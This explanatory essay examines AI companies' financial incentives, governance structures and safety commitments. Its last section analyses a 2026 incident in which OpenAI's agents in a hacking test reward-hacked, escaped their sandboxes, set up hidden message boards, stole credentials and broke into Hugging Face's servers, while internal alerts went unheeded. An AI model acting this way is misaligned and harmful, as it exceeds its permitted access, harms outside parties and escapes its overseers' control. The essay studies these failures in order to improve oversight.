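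Amodei wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they have complied with every AI safety law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, agrees but thinks that liability "cannot do the job on its own". The example supports both views. The company counts the $900 billion only because it is liable, but liability still leaves out more than $9 trillion of the harm.

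A company has more reason to delay if its rivals also wait, because it might then lose 1 percentage point of its chance at the prize instead of 5. The delay would cost it $5 billion and bring a benefit worth $18 billion, so even a selfish company would choose it. The rivals wouldn't have to match the delay perfectly, because the company would still gain as long as waiting lowered its chance by less than 3.6 points.

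A more valuable company also has more to lose. A company worth $1.25 trillion, roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic are worth, would break even on the original delay. But the prize it is competing for would presumably be bigger too.

Real executives don't think only about money, and a disaster on this scale could kill them and their families. Askell and colleagues don't find a purely selfish company plausible, but use it as a worst case. They worry that treating companies as if they cared only about profit could help make them that way.

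### The money behind the leading companies

Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the documents for its share sale. That was 45% more than in the previous quarter, though growth had slowed. The company's adjusted operating margin was 11%, so it kept 11 cents of every dollar of revenue after running costs, not counting some costs that companies leave out of adjusted figures.

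Mowshowitz also explains that Anthropic's reported loss of $80 billion came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. As the company becomes more valuable, those shares are worth more, and it has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion.

Computing bills are a more serious source of pressure. Parekh estimates that Anthropic has committed to $895 billion of future spending and OpenAI to $750 billion. Each sum is about eleven times the company's current annual revenue. A company still has to pay for the computers it has ordered if it slows down. Neither company can pay without growing enormously, which will be hard if its models fall behind.

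Anthropic can afford a short delay more easily than a long one. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion even before it sold shares to the public, and customers keep paying for existing models while they wait for a new one. Financial pressure makes it difficult for Anthropic to slow down for years, but it doesn't justify refusing to wait a few weeks.

The share sale has raised expectations further. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it may have to issue later, up from $965 billion in May. People who bought at $83 expected a great deal of growth. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in its own share sale in June, CBS News reported, so at least two of the four leading companies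 now have public shareholders with similar hopes.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety when it addressed these investors. By his account, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and it warned that it would lose to its rivals without this. A month later, Amodei called for a speed limit on the same process. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since Amodei wants to prevent "full" self-improvement, with no human involved, and a company selling shares has to warn buyers of anything that could hurt the business. But an investor and a worried citizen could form quite different ideas of what Anthropic plans to do.

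### Can a company hold back and stay in front?

A pessimist might argue that the character of a company's leaders hardly matters. On this view, careful companies earn less, so they can buy less computing power and fall behind their competitors, until only companies that put profit first remain at the frontier.

Two cases from the autumn of 2026 count against the strictest version of this argument. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Two months later, its best model was level with Anthropic's. Anthropic then also delayed training its latest model, by at least six weeks, to make sure that it met safety standards (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Lotz (2026) reported the announcement on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

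Anthropic also began a trial of a voluntary waiting period. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. This gives its researchers time to study the new model before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's trial period.

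None of this proves that the companies put safety before profit. A company that cared only about money might also delay a model that deceives its users, because customers would complain and some would leave. The delays have also been short, and a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a year-long one, or could stay at the frontier if it did.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it had little choice.

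Amodei also thinks caution can help a company compete. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts good staff and customers and so pushes its rivals to copy it. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

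This is a plausible way for good habits to spread, since talented researchers are scarce. Mowshowitz likes it but suspects that some applicants name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. His more serious objection is that Anthropic tries to stay ahead so that its rivals will improve their safety practices, but this also makes them hurry. If even the best practices are still far too weak, AI development speeds up and the protection gained in exchange is inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He also concedes that a company can lead a race to the top without being ahead, though with less influence, which weakens the safety argument for staying ahead.

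### Who inside a company can say no

At OpenAI, senior managers can overrule their safety advisers, so only the board could refuse something the managers want. Anthropic has tried to solve the problem by changing who controls the company.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of other people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its share sale, describes that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The duty to balance these interests gives its directors a good defence if they sacrifice some profit for safety, but it doesn't specify how much they should sacrifice.

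A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic intends the trust to be independent, with trustees who have no financial interest in the company and who know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them choose these directors but pays them nothing.

The seven founders control most other decisions. Together they own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so they can outvote all the other shareholders combined. This share pays nothing either.

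This arrangement should work well against investors who want to rush out a dangerous model, because they can't elect a director without the consent of the founders or the Trust. Many listed companies have founders with extra votes, but it's unusual for people who earn nothing from a company's success to choose most of its directors.

The arrangement is much weaker if the founders themselves want to take the risk. As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees have their own class of shares, with votes on certain limited matters. Some might side with the Trust, since Anthropic staff have told reporters that they fear the company's unreleased models. But many employees presumably also own ordinary shares and would become richer if the company grew faster.

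Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks well suited to governing a company but not to AI safety. Anthropic can answer that it looks for trustees with expertise in AI safety and that their lack of a financial stake makes them more objective. That is a fair answer about motives, but the trustees act by choosing directors, which is a slow way to stop a particular model. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive, Amodei, and one other official had the final say on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Amodei is also one of the company's seven founders.

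Trusting Anthropic therefore mostly means trusting its founders. They have protected themselves from shareholders who might want less caution, but have left few people who could force them to be more careful. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust will really run the company only after enough founders have left.

### An attempt to agree on limits

If a company loses less by being cautious when its competitors are cautious too, the companies could try to agree on shared precautions. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such an agreement in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to set shared limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen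 as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. They add that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". This matches the worked example, in which a company loses 5 points if it waits alone but only 1 if its rivals wait too.

Any such agreement needs a way to measure how capable a model is. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, instead.

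Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure on 22 November. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, this is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in the score can therefore mean a very large change in what a model can do, so companies would have to set any limit very carefully.

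The proposal leaves out the parts that would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without such checks, a company that stopped at the limit would have to take its rivals' word that they had stopped too.

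Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of a shared measure, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate. But he listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it could push them towards a riskier kind of training.

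The first and third problems have the same cause. Companies measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can make the model far more capable without changing its measured loss. The Rupture Brief cites Kaplan's figures for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. If an agreement limited only the loss, companies could comply and put their effort into reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path".

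Comparing companies would also be difficult because each measures loss on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. A loss of 0.76 at OpenAI might correspond to a different number at Anthropic. A common test would solve this, but a company might then train its models on similar material or delay the measurement until it suited its plans.

Kaplan's reply is more practical about enforcement because it includes outside evaluators who would work inside the companies. Anthropic has already begun to admit some, a step the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has also encouraged. A company would find it much harder to mislead an evaluator with a single number if the evaluator saw both the first stage of training and the reinforcement learning.

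Sharing loss curves could backfire, because in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, companies take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. But they also note that secrecy gets in the way of trust, and without trust the companies can't reach an agreement. Publishing the curves will probably do more good than harm if limits follow. If none do, the companies will know more about how close their rivals are and have another reason to hurry.

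Any agreement would also have to include enough companies. If only OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Google and xAI could overtake them, and even if all the American companies did, they would still have to think about China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with the Chinese government. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a lead that allows a few months of caution won't be enough.

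## Whether the companies have kept their safety promises

An agreement to slow down would achieve little if the companies didn't keep it. They have made public safety promises since 2023, to two American presidents and at an international summit, so there is a record to examine.

### How to audit a promise

An auditor first finds the promise's exact wording, because an announcement is often grander than the text behind it. The auditor then decides what would count as breaking the promise, preferably before looking at any evidence, and searches the public record. The auditor also checks who may change the promise and whether anyone else has to agree.

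In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect model weights. They promised to keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment", limit access to "those whose job function requires it", and set up a "robust" programme to detect threats from insiders (quoted in Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

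The rule on access is the easiest to test, because a company breaks it if it lets an employee who doesn't need the weights copy them. The "appropriately secure" requirement is much harder to test, because the text doesn't specify what kind of attacker the company must keep out. The insider programme only has to match the protection a company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so a company that guarded all its secrets badly could still comply with that part.

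Wang and colleagues searched what the companies themselves had published up to the end of 2024. These five had published adequate evidence for at least one part:

| Part of the promise | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment for the weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Programme to detect insider threats | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Access only for staff who need it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

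A company with a "no" here may still have kept its promise. Google, for example, may well have had a programme for catching insiders that it never described. An auditor needs to be able to answer "can't tell" as well as "kept" or "broken", and "can't tell" is the right verdict for most of this promise.

The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Officials presented the commitments as a stopgap, writing in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the administration was moving "urgently on regulatory action" in the meantime. But a company that stopped early would face no penalty.

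The scope of the commitments also changed. The July version covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", so it did not cover a new model that only matched OpenAI's GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

### What the 2025 audit found

Wang and colleagues did this for all eight commitments, which they split into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored 16 companies: the original seven, the eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, since it is hard to say what a company must do to "advance privacy".

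OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. xAI had not signed, so it has no score. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, because its tables give Palantir full marks while its text lists Palantir among the zeros.) Some of those zeros matter less than others, because several signatories mostly don't develop models and Meta released the weights of its main model, although it still had unreleased models to protect.

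The study's main limitation is that it scores only what companies disclose. Just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything, so a company may be doing more than it discloses. Withholding details about security can also be sensible, because publishing them would help attackers.

That excuse is only partly convincing, because for each part of the weight-security promise, at least one company had found something it could safely publish. Secrecy makes even less sense for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, since a reward can't attract reports if nobody knows about it. Yet companies averaged only 34% on that promise, and eight scored zero.

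Some of the scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them had nothing to label because they made no models that produce either. Meta's work with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they presumably wanted to advertise anyway. A high score therefore doesn't show that the promise changed a company's behaviour.

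Practices have changed since the end of 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to how the companies rank today. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models from inside the company. California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a safety framework; publishing one used to be voluntary. Anthropic has dropped a promise that was stricter than anything in the White House text.

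### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The group was more international than the White House one and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. xAI also signed. The commitments aimed for better risk management, more accountability, and enough openness for outsiders to follow what the companies were doing.

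Seoul was different because companies had to write their own detailed rules. Gallagher, whose organisation, the Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, says the major American developers promised world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks and follow them. A framework with definite thresholds is much easier to audit than a pledge to be "appropriately secure", but the company gets to choose the thresholds.

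xAI provides the clearest test. It published a first draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. The new version barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher thinks that dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous in a model that acts by itself, as coding models often do. Unless the framework contained an exception for coding, this was a breach, and it came within days.

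Google's case is harder to judge. Its framework calls for new safety tests when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning, and the new version scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing tests still applied, and later added that Google had done further tests before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. She may be right, but outsiders couldn't check which model it ran on or see the further tests.

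The dispute over OpenAI was about the wording of its safety framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the framework, this rating required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found no ambiguity in the wording.

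OpenAI's reading is troubling even if the wording was unclear. It requires a protection only if the model has an ability that the company can't measure well, so the protection might never be required. A cautious company would have assumed the model had the ability until it could show otherwise.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the core commitment to stop development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

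One reason was competition, since Kaplan didn't want Anthropic to bind itself alone. Another, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, was that it had put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models weren't yet capable enough to trigger the rules. When a test result can force a company into a ruinous pause, everyone involved has a reason to hope for a different result, which makes the tests less trustworthy. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

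This argument is serious, because a strict rule can do harm if it makes people less honest about whether it applies. But it supports giving the measurement to an outside tester at least as much as it supports dropping the pause, since a tester with no stake in the release wouldn't feel the same pressure.

The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies "can and will" discard such policies once they become inconvenient. They reasoned that frontier developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who won't pay for billion-dollar training runs and then accept commitments that reduce their returns. On this view, it makes little difference whether a company was sincere when it made the promise.

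Gallagher also objects to how Anthropic handled California's SB 53, a law it had publicly endorsed. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic satisfied it by publishing a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. That document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them. Anthropic left its detailed promises in the voluntary policy, where it could change them without breaking the law, and it changed them within a few months.

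Anthropic has made itself easier to audit than most companies. Wang and colleagues praise a page on its website that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Because the company changed its policy openly, people could object. A company that kept the old wording but quietly reinterpreted it to require less would have looked more reliable than Anthropic, even though it was less reliable.

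### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a new agreement with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign it.

The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and audit that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

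1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
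4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The design resembles the way large companies check their accounts, and each layer can catch mistakes in the one before. It goes beyond the 2023 promises, which asked for outside experts to attack the models in tests but not for an outside audit of the company's controls. However, the auditor reports to the company's own board. Wang and colleagues had recommended that the public be able to verify future commitments, which a confidential report to a board wouldn't allow.

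Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, so no regulator can fine a company just for ignoring it. A company that did so would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which may matter. When the government's AI task force began work in October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

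The signatories and their allies disagreed about how much the accord achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves room for later laws, but the companies agreed to carry out its measures whether or not any are passed.

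Most of the criticism concerns what the accord leaves open. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, argues that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). A company could comply fully and still give its auditor very little to examine. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, describes the measures as voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that such commitments need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

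*Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out that the accord also doesn't name any auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from a stricter rule, but her question is a good one, because an auditor has a reason not to upset the company that chooses and pays it.

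The original text had no deadlines, but in early December the companies and the task force agreed on some, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

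These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company could hire one on 31 December with a narrow brief, receive no findings for two years, and truthfully say that it had met the hiring deadline.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop the promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the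 psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's words and actions don't match and still disagree about which should change. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how widely people distrust the company than of what it should do.

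Anthropic told its investors that it needed self-improving AI to keep up, which gives some support to the charge of inconsistency. The company's general defence is Amodei's "Race to the Top", and by the end of November he could also point to the delay in training its latest model.

Anthropic waited nine months even though it had already removed the promise that might have required it to, so dropping the promise didn't mean abandoning caution. But nobody outside the company could have counted on that delay in advance, and the purpose of a promise is to let people count on it. The statement also doesn't show that Anthropic is less reliable than its competitors. xAI appears to have ignored a limit within a week of publishing it, and Gallagher herself doesn't consider Anthropic's case the worst.

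### When a company can rewrite its own promise

Companies need to be able to revise their safety policies. Developers wrote the first ones for much weaker models, and some of the tests in them are now useless. Holding OpenAI to the hacking test on which Astra got full marks, for example, would not have made anyone safer. Companies also discover risks that they hadn't thought of.

This is a much better defence of changing the tests and safeguards than of removing the consequence of failing. Anthropic could have rewritten every threshold and still promised not to continue without adequate protection. It also knew about competition from the start, because it had powerful rivals when it first made the promise. The better defence is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. If so, keeping the promise could make the world less safe, but then Anthropic should have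 made the original promise conditional on what its rivals did.

A promise that a company can change by itself still has some force, because the company loses staff, customers and goodwill by abandoning it. Suppose a company would, for its own reasons, accept a pause costing up to $3 billion, and that abandoning a public promise to pause would cost it another $2 billion. With the promise, it will accept a pause costing up to $5 billion. If the pause would cost $20 billion, it will abandon the promise. The figures are invented, but they show why such promises fail when the stakes are highest, because the cost of a pause can keep growing while the cost of abandoning the promise stays about the same.

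Public criticism like the November statement makes breaking a safety promise a little more damaging for a company. It doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much, since the company sold its shares that same month for more than it had planned to ask.

Companies could make their promises harder to change. They could give six months' notice before weakening a policy, or agree that no change applies to a model already in training, so that they couldn't move a threshold just as a model was about to cross it. Requiring someone else's consent would be the most effective option. A bank can rely on a loan agreement because the borrower can't change it without the bank's consent. State law doesn't yet provide anything similar for AI. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, but Gallagher notes that the law doesn't stop the company from weakening the framework first.

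## What the 2026 OpenAI agent escape showed about control inside a company

Even if a company never rewrites a promise, keeping it depends on staff noticing when a model has gone beyond its limits and telling someone who can stop it. OpenAI's staff had several chances to do this in the summer of 2026, when the company's agents broke out of a hacking test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Both companies have published accounts of the break-in, so outsiders can compare what staff at each company knew and when.

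### The test and the break-in

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking ability before deciding what safeguards they needed. It was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and meant to keep them from communicating with one another. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in shared software, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems, looking for anything that would help them pass the test. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code.

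In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which both work on AI safety. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sells to customers.

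The agents did little damage compared with what they could have done with that access. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models that other developers download.

### Who noticed what

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw this, and saw an agent using an improvised message board |
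| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert during a hacking test | On-call staff investigated and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' activity knocked out the shared software | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromised Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week |
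| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

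The on-call staff who answered the June alert traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared software to leave messages for one another and to reach other parts of the network. The team that saw an agent on the internet in May had also seen the messages. Yet when the shared software failed in July, the leaders who handled the response didn't know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

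The leaders therefore treated the outage as a security problem in one piece of software. Staff fixed the flaws they had found, removed the agents' credentials and restarted the tests within two days. By 8 July agents had found new flaws, reached the internet again and built another message board.

OpenAI suspected little when it called on 17 July. It had read about the attack in Hugging Face's announcement and worried that it might be one of the victims.

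### What the delays measure

OpenAI made the link about 55 days after the first sighting in late May. For the first 46 days, it could still have prevented the attack, which began on 11 July. For the next nine, it did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The 55-day gap mostly reflects how long people inside the company could know about a warning without the company acting on it.

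Stopping in May might have produced a better-behaved model as well as closing the way out. OpenAI was training the research model during the weeks when agents could reach the internet and exchange messages. It later reviewed one training run and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common as the run went on. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward, including breaking a rule.

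The June alert worked and staff found the cause, but the people who received the warning decided that the test could continue. That decision led to the 23-day delay between the alert and 20 July, which more sensors wouldn't have shortened. Stopping that one test wouldn't by itself have prevented the later ones, but someone would then have had to decide whether it was safe to start again.

Their decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so the test sets off the same alarms as a real attack, and the person on call has to tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then staff knew that agents had gained administrator-level control over software outside their own sandboxes.

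OpenAI detected trouble on 19 July, eight days after the compromise of Hugging Face began and six days after it ended. Its monitoring was worse than this delay suggests, because the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July, and OpenAI might have learned of its part in the attack from Hugging Face.

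Hugging Face detected the intrusion within five days. It had the advantage of watching its own servers, where the damage was. But OpenAI was running the agents and could read their reasoning, in which some of them explicitly discussed attacking Hugging Face.

OpenAI also took more than five and a half hours to react on 19 July itself. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and the company began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 entries in the system where OpenAI kept passwords and keys, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. These agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from one foothold at Hugging Face to high-level control of several groups of its machines, so a response that a security team might consider quick against human intruders could be too slow against them.

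### Missing knowledge and poor organisation

OpenAI's account points to several causes: its models pursued a test score by unintended means, the company had switched off safeguards for the test, and warning signs didn't reach the people in charge. One way to sort these causes is by whether anyone at the company already knew how to prevent the harm. The company lacked knowledge if nobody did, but it was badly organised if somebody did and it made no difference.

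The models' behaviour comes closest to being a problem that OpenAI simply does not know how to solve. Researchers call it reward hacking, which means that a model earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. In one training exercise, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the exercise, copied the original and was rewarded for the perfect match. OpenAI has studied such cheating for a decade and patches most of the cases it finds, but has no reliable way to prevent it.

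The test made cheating more tempting. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers' agents get, and found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to go beyond their limits.

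OpenAI can reasonably reply that testing the limits of a model's ability requires tasks that no model has solved. But it could have given agents a safe way to report that a task was impossible, and it now trains them to report this.

The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents had worked out early on how to produce the answers to their tasks. They kept going because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, and they were looking for a way to fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the program made no such check.

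Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but others joined despite recognising this. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Training had evidently taught the models to recognise the boundary but not to respect it reliably. The company lacked a training method that would make them do so, and no change to its management could have supplied one.

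Switching off the safeguards was partly justified, because a filter that blocks hacking would ruin a test of hacking ability. That reason doesn't apply to monitors that read an agent's reasoning and alert a person when something looks wrong, since an agent can hack just as well while being monitored. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents. Through a failure of organisation, it didn't use them on these tests, where the danger was greatest.

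OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its methods after studying this incident. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did in June.

OpenAI also reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it gives to customers' agents. In these preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. Even that might not have been enough to prevent a serious attack, because agents can share what they find. One hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others went on to use.

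At first, even the maker of the shared software didn't know about its flaws. After the July outage, OpenAI couldn't have known what the next flaw would be, but it knew its agents could find new ones in that software, and it still let them use a rebuilt version.

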